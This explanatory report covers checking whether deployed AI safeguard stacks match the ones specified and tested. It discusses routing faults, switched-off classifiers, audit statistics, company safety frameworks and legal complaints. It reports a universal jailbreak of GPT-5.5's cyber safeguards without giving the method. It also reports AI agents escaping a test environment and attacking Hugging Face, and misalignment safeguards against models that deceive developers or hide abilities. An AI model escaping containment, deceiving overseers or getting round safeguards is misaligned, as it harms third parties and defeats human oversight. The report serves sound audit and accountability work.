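# Verifying that a deployed AI system's safeguards match those originally specified

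## The specified, the tested and the deployed safeguards

AI developers publish descriptions of the measures they take against harmful use. The model refuses some requests, filters block some answers, and staff close the accounts of people who persist. Verifying deployed safeguards means checking whether the system that real users interact with has these measures as described. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need reliable ways to check this, and that published information alone is not enough because many of the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

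### One request on its way through the stack

A safeguard stack is the full set of layers that limit harmful use or behaviour of a system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model and the protections around it, gives a fairly detailed example. The card covers several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.5 for help breaking into a company's network. The user's account matters because OpenAI gives verified defenders wider permissions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The model reads the request together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, so it may refuse this one. If it answers, a fast classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) determines whether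 the exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second monitor, which is a reasoning model, places the response in a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. If the account's activity passes certain risk thresholds, automated systems and sometimes human staff review the account, and OpenAI can restrict or ban it.

One layer of safeguards often catches attacks that another misses. In tests of the biological safeguards, expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) got the model itself to fail after sustained effort, but OpenAI reports that the classifier identified the high-priority attacks. A fault that let some requests bypass the classifier would leave them to a model that experts can already defeat.

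Developers also try to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* separates security controls, which aim to prevent this theft, from deployment measures, which target misuse. Security controls can fail without changing the answers users receive, so checking them takes different methods.

### Three configurations and two links

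The specified configuration is the dated description of the promised safeguards, including their components, versions, thresholds and scope. The tested configuration is the version of the system that evaluators examined. The deployed configuration is the version that handles real users' requests, on every route those requests take. Requests may reach a single model through the developer's own app, its programming interface (API) for other companies' software, and the cloud providers that resell access.

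To judge how well real users are protected, an evaluator has to check both that the tested system had the specified components and settings and that users get that same system. Either can be true without the other, and if either is false, a good test result gives little evidence of how well users are protected.

Developers often break the first link on purpose, because an evaluator who wants to measure what a model could do if misused needs a version that does not refuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a representative launch checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes evaluations that deliberately ran Claude models without their cyber safeguards. Results from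 such versions measure capability and cannot count as tests of the safeguard stack. OpenAI's estimates of disallowed content on typical user traffic also don't test the full stack, because they cover the model alone. The company expects lower rates in production, where the other layers operate.

The same system card describes a case in which the first link broke by accident. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works across many different requests. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer agentic exchanges. OpenAI then made several updates to the stack, but UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective, because of what OpenAI describes as "a configuration issue in the version provided".

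The wording places the fault in the version the evaluators received and does not imply that users got a faulty one. This still left a gap in the evidence, because UK AISI had shown that an earlier stack could be beaten but had no valid test of its replacement. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns. That is some evidence that the final safeguards worked, but it is the developer's own account and concerns attacks other than the one UK AISI found.

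### An invented service with a routing fault

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. According to its specification, a classifier runs on every request and blocks 95% of the harmful ones. In deployment, a routing fault causes 10% of requests to bypass the classifier.

| Harmful requests per day | Specified | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 100 |
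| Reaching the classifier | 100 | 90 |
| Blocked | 95 | 85.5 |
| Passing | 5 | 14.5 |

The ten requests that miss the classifier all pass, as do 5% of the 90 that reach it. The overall pass rate is therefore 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 5% = 14.5%, nearly three times the specified 5%. The classifier works as promised on the requests it receives, so a laboratory test of the classifier would still show the advertised 95% block rate.

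In these figures, "passing" means passing the classifier, though a trained refusal might still stop some of these requests. The figures also depend on harmful requests taking the faulty route as often as harmless ones do. If people with harmful aims all used that route, the classifier would block none of their requests, even though the fault would still affect only about a tenth of the traffic.

### Match, equivalence and effectiveness

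Configuration match means that the deployed components, versions, settings and scope are the same as those specified. The invented service fails on scope because its specification requires the classifier to run on every request, and the deployed classifier does not.

Behavioural equivalence is a looser relation, which holds when two configurations respond alike to the same requests, within a stated margin. For example, Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, each needing its own optimisations. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company holds these implementations to strict equivalence standards. Users should get answers of the same quality from all of them.

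Whether two configurations seem equivalent depends on the requests used to compare them. If the classifier in the invented service never blocks a harmless request, the specified and deployed configurations treat the 999,900 harmless requests identically. They differ on 9.5 harmful requests a day, fewer than one in 100,000 of all requests. An evaluator who compared them on a random sample of ordinary traffic would almost certainly call them equivalent, even though they differ greatly on harmful requests.

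Effectiveness is how well a safeguard prevents the harm it is meant to prevent, whether or not it is the safeguard that was specified. A system can match its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the specification names a classifier that recognises harmful requests only in English, and the operator runs exactly that classifier on every request. Harmful requests in Portuguese will still get through. Conversely, an operator might replace the specified classifier with a newer one that blocks 97% of harmful requests and forget to update the specification. Users lose nothing by the change, but the system no longer matches its specification. An evaluator should report the mismatch because the old test results describe a component that no longer runs.

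UK AISI's jailbreak showed that a determined expert could defeat the safeguards under test. This finding concerns the safeguards' effectiveness, and it would have been just as serious if every component had matched the specification.

### How a mismatch arises

Deployed safeguards can differ from the tested ones because someone makes a simple error, such as setting a threshold wrongly or leaving a component switched off after maintenance. They can also differ because of configuration drift, the gradual change of a system after its test, even if each change is sensible by itself. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic rewrote part of the code that Claude uses to select words and removed an older workaround that no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its removal exposed the fault.

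Anthropic's post-mortem documents a real routing fault in detail. The fault affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic reports no lapse of safeguards. But the mechanism is the same as in the invented service, where some requests go to machines with the wrong configuration.

From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, which distributes traffic among servers, raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The first fix came on 4 September.

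The error affected some platforms and users much more than others. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An evaluator who had tested only through Google would in practice have found nothing. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users were affected far more often than average. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

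Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Another was that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. If the company that owns the servers can take weeks to find such a fault, outside evaluators should not expect a quick check to reveal it. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

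Exceptions for particular customers can produce a different sort of mismatch, which someone has usually approved. Anthropic gives some manually vetted users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and OpenAI's Trusted Access programme has a similar purpose. If the specification names such exceptions, the deployed system still matches it. Problems arise when an exception covers more people than its designers intended.

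In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had blocked nothing for eleven months, starting in May 2025, on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude. Two press accounts agree on the facts, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026). A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This suggests that the mismatch, though large, did little or no damage. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it is now more likely to have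 other, similar issues it doesn't know about.

The last source is deliberate cost-cutting. Every monitor that reads an answer uses computing power and adds delay, so an operator under pressure could run the expensive one on only part of the traffic. It could also answer with a cheaper model than the one it names, which is called model substitution. Anthropic states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Ordinary customers cannot check such a statement, which a dishonest operator would also make.

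### What an evaluator may be allowed to see

An evaluator with black-box access can only send requests and read the responses, as any customer can. Requests sent from an ordinary account reach the deployed configuration, at least on the route that account uses. More privileged access may not, because a special connection that the developer opens for evaluators reaches whatever the developer has placed behind it, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5.

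For Brundage and colleagues, deeper access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company can keep some of this under close control, for instance by letting a few members of the audit team read certain material on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Document access already happens. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a non-public supplement with some results of its own internal monitoring. METR also drew on a version of the risk report containing five passages that the public version omits.

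Documents and interviews can establish what a company intended and what its staff believe is running, but not which program handled a given request. To establish that, an evaluator needs records from the serving system itself or some technical proof. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four assurance levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

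### False alarms, power and confidence bounds

An evaluator with black-box access works from a sample, so chance affects the results. Suppose the evaluator tests the invented service with 100 harmful probes, which are requests sent to learn how the system responds. The evaluator decides in advance to flag the service if ten or more get past the classifier.

The false-alarm rate is the chance that this test wrongly flags a system. A service that really lets 5% through will, by chance, let through ten or more of 100 probes about 2.8% of the time. Power is the chance that the test flags a system that really differs. With the routing fault and its 14.5% pass rate, the test flags the system about 93% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also reduce power, while using more probes can improve both rates.

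A confidence bound shows how high the true pass rate could still be, given the result. If five of the 100 probes pass, the 95% upper bound is about 10.2%. A system with a higher true rate would produce five or fewer passes less than one time in twenty. The result is therefore good evidence against a true rate of 14.5%, but it falls well short of proving a rate of 5%, since 8% or 9% would also fit.

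The test's power depends heavily on the size of the fault. If the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, the pass rate would rise only from 5% to 5.76%. The same test would then flag the system about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it flags a system without the error.

These figures also assume that each probe is routed independently. Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on one server, breaks that assumption. If the evaluator sends all 100 probes in one conversation, there is a 10% chance that every probe misses the classifier and a 90% chance that none does. The power of the test then drops from 93% to about 13%.

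## Turning a promise into statements that can be checked

An evaluator could test the invented service because its specification contained numbers that let anyone work out beforehand what a faithful deployment would do. Companies rarely write their promises this way. In one paragraph of a safety policy, a company may describe a component, say how well it hopes the component will perform, and add a caveat about when it applies. The evaluator has to separate these before testing.

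### Extracting the claims

The evaluator starts by collecting every document in which the developer makes promises about its safeguards. These include the safety framework (the company's policy for managing severe risks), the system card, contracts with customers and filings with regulators. The documents often overlap. OpenAI has two frameworks in force, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, as well as a system card for each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a coding model from February 2026, is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and omits some details because they could help attackers. An evaluator with privileged access should ask for the full report, which may fill those gaps.

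Next, the evaluator saves a dated copy of each document and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A company's own list of changes is no substitute for these copies because it may leave some changes out. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog in the framework's appendix was incomplete.

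The evaluator then turns each promise in the frozen copies into one or more claims. A claim is ready to check when it specifies a component, a version, a threshold, a scope, any exceptions, an acceptance rule (the result that counts as keeping the promise) and the evidence needed to decide. Suppose the operator of the invented service has published the sentence "a classifier sees every request". The evaluator and the operator might make it checkable as follows.

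| Entry | What the sentence leaves open | Agreed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which classifier, and what "sees" means | The misuse classifier reads the full request and returns a score before the user gets an answer |
| Version | Any classifier would do | Version 4, identified by its hash |
| Threshold | No threshold given | The service blocks requests that score above 0.8 |
| Scope | Whether "every" includes all routes | The app, the API and cloud resellers, including follow-up messages |
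| Exceptions | None mentioned | None |
| Acceptance rule | Whether one missed request breaks the promise | At most 10 in 1,000,000 requests get an answer without a score |
| Evidence | Not stated | Serving records that pair each answered request with its score |

An operator could run the classifier on all traffic, ignore the scores and still keep its promise, because the original sentence doesn't require the classifier to block anything. The 95% block rate is a separate claim that needs its own test set and acceptance rule.

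With the routing fault, the system answers 100,000 requests a day without scoring them, ten thousand times the allowance of ten. But if all ten unscored requests within the allowance were harmful, the classifier would miss 4.5 of the other 90 harmful requests, so 14.5 would pass, the same number as under the routing fault. The evaluator could therefore add a rule specifically for harmful requests, or ask why the ten requests went unscored.

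OpenAI comes fairly close to this form in parts of the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and measured this on data that represents production traffic. It reports that, on a deliberately difficult set, the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the responses it should have caught. An evaluator can't multiply these figures to get a block rate for the whole stack, because they come from different data.

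The card also gives a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both components without defining the term. It might mean the share of time that a monitor is running or the share of requests that it processes. If a monitor processed 99.9% of requests in a service that receives a million a day, 1,000 a day would go unscreened. The version of the reasoning monitor is also uncertain, because red-teamers tested it alongside earlier models and OpenAI changed its configuration a few times during the tests.

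### Four meanings of "the same"

Even with a complete claim, an evaluator who reports that the deployed safeguards are "the same" as the specified ones could mean several things. The strictest meaning is that the deployed system runs identical files for the model, the classifier and their settings. Comparing hashes can establish this if the evaluator has good reason to believe that the hash came from the machine that serves users. Identical files can still behave differently in different environments. Checking only the model's weights would have missed the compiler fault that affected Claude in August 2025, because the fault was in the software around the model.

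In a looser sense, the deployed program g matches the specified program f if both give the same response to every possible request x, so that f(x) = g(x). An engineer who rewrites a filter in a faster programming language aims for this, and succeeds even though the files differ. Testing can refute the claim with a single counterexample but can't confirm it, because some requests always remain untried. Confirming it requires a code inspection or a mathematical proof. This standard also suits language models badly because they usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model may answer the same question differently twice.

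For such systems it makes more sense to require the same distribution of responses within a margin. Each configuration gives every possible response to a request some probability. The total variation distance between two configurations, for a given request, is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. The requirement is that this distance, averaged over a stated population of requests D, does not exceed a margin ε:

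average over x in D of TV(P_specified(· | x), P_deployed(· | x)) ≤ ε

The result depends on both D and ε. In the invented service, if only blocking counts and the classifier again never blocks a harmless request, the distance averages 0.095 over harmful requests (the gap between the two pass rates) but only 0.0000095 over all traffic. With a margin of 0.01, the deployed service fails on harmful requests but passes on all traffic, where the average distance is about a thousandth of the margin. Statisticians call ε an equivalence margin, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing any results.

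In the loosest sense, a deployed safeguard matches the specified one if it produces the same rate of outcomes, which compares only totals. Suppose the specified classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, scattered over many subjects. A replacement misses every request about nerve agents and no others, and those also make up 5% of harmful requests. The miss rates are equal, but the replacement would be far more useful to someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

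The wording of a claim usually shows which meaning it needs.

| Claim | Meaning of "the same" |
|---|---|
| Version 4 of the classifier runs on every request | Same artefact, with the same settings and scope |
| The service rejects every request from a banned account | Same response to every input |
| Users get equivalent answers on every cloud platform | Same distribution of responses within a margin |
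| The classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests | Same rate of outcomes on a named set of requests |

Configuration match requires the strictest of these relations, because a different component can behave identically to the one specified. If the evaluator can establish only a looser relation than the claim requires, the report should name the looser one. For example, a 95% block rate in a test could come from version 4 of the classifier, version 3, or another company's product.

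### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this detail companies supply. It covers the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and scores each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

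Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards, the median was 21%, and such a company would again score 54%.

An 18% score doesn't mean that an evaluator could check 18% of a framework, because some criteria concern matters such as whether the company has an executive risk officer, and Stelling and colleagues set a standard they describe as aspirational. Their finding about discretionary wording is more relevant to verification. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Companies also tend to promise future safeguards without specifying them.

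A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whatever it does. At most, an evaluator could look for a record that somebody considered it. Such sentences should stay in the list of claims, marked as impossible to check, because dropping them would make the verdict seem to cover more of the framework than it does. It is clear from reading these phrases that they rule nothing out. Their low scores are not independent evidence of a problem, because the scoring rules gave discretionary wording lower marks from the start.

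The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company with vague documents and good practice would score worse than one with precise documents and poor practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

A precise threshold helps, but its scope can still be disputed, as happened with a rule xAI published in August 2025. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents findings from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks such policies. The rule barred xAI from deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed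 for coding.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project has also accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, in a February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy such models until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards achieve this, and OpenAI's leadership decides, so the acceptance rule is the company's own judgement. An outsider might verify that the group met and gave its advice, but has no threshold for checking whether the risks were sufficiently minimized.

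The dispute is about a more specific duty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before the complaint, lists what High cyber capability triggers. The list includes, with the qualifier "probably", misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that works against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or hiding its abilities. Internal deployment means use within the company, whereas most safeguards concern outside customers.

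Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card, the company concedes that the wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone requires the safeguards. It says it meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks.

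The two sides hardly disagree about what OpenAI had in place. According to the card, the company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and such monitoring doesn't prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require. If the duty applied, OpenAI's own description suggests that the company had not met it.

Whether the duty applied depends on the wording of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who reached the same conclusion. The word "probably" in the LessWrong analysis slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity, but the analyst's best guess was still the reading the Midas Project later adopted.

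OpenAI's narrower reading is also hard to check because the company, by its own account, has no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the card, OpenAI describes the new model's results in simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The improved model may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, but outsiders can't check this without a stated level. An evaluator should report a mismatch under the broader reading and inconclusive evidence under the narrower one.

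In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

### The complaint about Astra

A further complaint followed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the promise at issue. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promises to assess each new model in four categories of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a tier from one to three in each. Each tier has its own safeguards.

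The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it was in compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document describes how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On its website, OpenAI similarly describes the newer framework as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal obligations.

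Here too, the evaluator has to divide the promise into separate claims. OpenAI might have assessed the models and given them tiers without publishing either the assessments or the tiers. The evaluator can confirm from the system cards that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers there, but would need access to internal records to establish that no tiers exist. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on whether the framework requires publication or only assessment.

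OpenAI's reply also leaves open whether an assessment under one framework can substitute for one under the other. This is plausible for cyber offence, since OpenAI evaluated Astra's cyber capability and placed it at "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It is much harder to defend for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. The evaluator should therefore record four claims, one for each category, rather than a single verdict on "risk tiers".

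### What the law makes of a published framework

These arguments have legal consequences under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Nolan explains that the frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which the act defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

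The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. An evaluator in Europe may therefore have to check the framework against the Code as well as the deployed system against the framework.

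Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 leaves the choice of rules entirely to the companies and requires only that they follow them. A precise promise therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. If a company promises to run a classifier on every request, a routing fault puts it in breach, whereas "we may apply classifiers as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The law makes written promises more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises that anyone can check.

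No court has yet settled what it means to break a framework. At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the two claims fall under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and no court had ruled on either when the article appeared. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over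 Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A judgment might clarify when a broken safety promise misleads the public but leave open what SB 53 requires.

### When the text changes after the promise

A company can also end a mismatch by rewriting the specification. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to put a certain safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet the safety thresholds. Gallagher, who criticises the change, adds that Anthropic had already written a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. She says this left the detailed commitments in the voluntary policy and only vague ones in the legally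 binding document.

Anthropic staff have given different reasons for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's reason is more interesting for an evaluator because, if he is right, a strict promise can distort the measurements that determine whether it applies, and a weaker promise might produce more accurate ones.

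Other revisions have more straightforward reasons. OpenAI expects to update its Frontier Governance Framework as model capabilities, evaluations and regulations develop. Stelling and colleagues accept that new attack methods may require new safeguards even when the model stays the same. They also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell this apart from sensible adaptation unless companies publish change logs that give reasons.

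The evaluator has to report against both the original and the current specification, as the invented service shows. Suppose the operator discovers the routing fault and, instead of repairing it, changes "every request" to "at least 90% of requests" in the specification. The deployed system now matches the current text but still fails the original, and 14.5% of harmful requests still get past the classifier. A report that used only the current text would record a match, and customers who had signed up under the original promise would not learn from it that their protection was worse than they had been told.

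The current text also matters because it is what new customers read. For each claim, the evaluator should give the result under both the original and current wording, with the date of the change and the company's stated reason. The date shows whether the company revised the promise before or after its system departed from it. OpenAI explained the autonomy condition in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and said it would make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework. The framework still had the old wording on the day the model was released.

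## Why outcome records cannot show that the safeguards match

Once a promise has fixed wording, outcome data such as incident reports, complaints and counts of harm might seem the easiest way to check it, because they require no access to the company's servers. Companies also use such data. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, treats the prevalence of jailbreaks in past deployments as evidence about safeguards, along with user reports and monitoring that reveal no significant misalignment.

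A system can have a good record even when its safeguards differ greatly from those specified. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse during the eleven months when its bioweapons classifiers were off for contractors, so an evaluator judging by outcomes would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

### Three unknowns behind one number

The harm that an evaluator observes is the product of three quantities:

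observed harm = harmful attempts × share that pass × share that come to light

An evaluator checking the safeguards needs to know what share of attempts get past them, but outcome records show only the product of that share, the number of attempts, and the reporting rate. A change in attempts or reporting can cancel out a change in the share. In statistical terms, the records fail to identify the share, because different values of it could produce the same records.

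Suppose that, in the invented service, one in every 1,000 harmful requests that pass leads to a reported incident. The table gives the expected number of incidents over 90 days and two ways the faulty service could produce the same record as the specified one.

| Situation | Attempts per day | Share that pass | Passing per day | Share that come to light | Expected incidents in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
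| As specified | 100 | 5% | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.45 |
| With the routing fault | 100 | 14.5% | 14.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Fault, fewer attempts | 34.5 | 14.5% | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.45 |
| Fault, fewer reports | 100 | 14.5% | 14.5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.45 |

Even if attempts and reporting stay constant, a 90-day record is weak evidence of whether the safeguards match. If incidents occur independently, the chance of having none is e^−m, where m is the expected number of incidents. That chance is about 64% for the specified service and 27% for the faulty one, so a clean record is about 2.4 times as likely if the service matches its specification. An evaluator who began with even odds would end up about 70% confident in a match.

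Waiting longer adds evidence slowly. A clean record must last about 315 days before it is twenty times as likely under the specified configuration as with the fault, and a service running the specified configuration has only a 21% chance of going that long without an incident. Exactly one incident in the first 90 days would also be weak evidence, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely with the fault as without it.

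These calculations also assume that the evaluator knows the number of attempts and the share that are discovered. Attempts are hard to count because people with harmful aims don't announce them, and the number of attempts can change quickly when somebody publishes a new jailbreak or a rival service becomes easier to abuse.

The share of incidents that people report is also hard to measure. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. In slides about its database of side-effect reports, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that nobody can use the reports to establish how often side effects occur, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market can influence how many people report. For AI, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial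 reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. It also takes the rise as a sign that assurance is falling behind deployment. That may be true, but growing use of AI or more diligent reporting could produce the same rise even if safeguards hadn't changed.

A fault can even reduce the number of recorded incidents. Suppose the operator of the invented service finds incidents by reviewing requests that the classifier scored just below its threshold. The ten harmful requests a day that bypass the classifier have no score, so reviewers can find incidents only among the 4.5 a day that it scored and let through. If they find one in 1,000 of those, the expected number of incidents in 90 days is 0.41 for the faulty service, slightly fewer than the 0.45 for a faithful one. Something similar happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the same flag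 had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Counting blocked requests as well as incidents gives the evaluator two numbers, which are not enough to determine three unknowns: the number of attempts, the share that the safeguards block, and the share of passed requests that come to light. With 34.5 attempts a day, the faulty service blocks about 29.5 and lets 5 pass. A faithful service with 31 attempts also blocks about 29.5, but lets only about 1.6 pass. The two services could still have the same incident count if one pass in 1,000 comes to light in the faithful service and one in 3,200 in the faulty one.

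### A proof that no decision rule can help

Behera and Payal (2026) prove in *Post-Audit Mirage* that a more sophisticated analysis of the same record cannot extract the answer when two situations produce the same evidence but call for opposite verdicts. They study the approval of updates that an AI agent proposes. A verifier reads a record made before deployment, then decides to deploy the update, hold it back or abstain.

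In one of their examples, an agent at a hospital proposes to give approved on-call clinicians a time-limited token for exporting data, and the stored audit contains no immediate violations. In the safe version, a gateway expires every token before the next shift. In the harmful version, a separate program keeps some tokens active longer, and a later routing change sends more records from a rare group of patients through sessions that use those tokens. Neither setting appears in the audit, so the verifier sees the same record in both cases.

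The proof is short. Let O be the record and U any random choice the verifier makes, such as a coin toss, which is independent of O. The verdict depends only on O and U. If O has the same probability distribution in the safe and harmful worlds, the verdict must have the same distribution in both too. Let d be the chance of deploying, h the chance of holding and r the chance of abstaining, so that d + h = 1 − r. Deploying is the error in the harmful world and holding is the error in the safe world. The two error rates are therefore d and h, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum:

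max(d, h) ≥ (1 − r)/2

A verifier who abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. One who never abstains must be wrong at least 50% of the time in one of them, which is no better than a coin toss.

Behera and Payal describe the theorem as an application of standard statistical arguments, and their contribution as a version that people can run. They built 272 pairs of simulated worlds, each with one safe world and one harmful one. Of these pairs, 100 concern access control, 100 scheduling and 72 server sharing. Each pair goes through 50 rounds of updates, giving 13,600 inputs that are byte-for-byte identical in the safe and harmful worlds. They then ran nine decision rules, ranging from "always hold" to statistical tests that update as evidence arrives. Every rule made the same sequence of decisions in both worlds of every pair.

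The rules received identical inputs, so a different result was hardly possible. The experiment confirms that the software doesn't leak the hidden answer, but it adds no evidence for the theorem, which the proof already establishes. Behera and Payal state that they constructed the equivalence and did not estimate how often it occurs in real deployments. The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 100 access-control pairs share one public audit pattern.

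### From outcomes back to configurations

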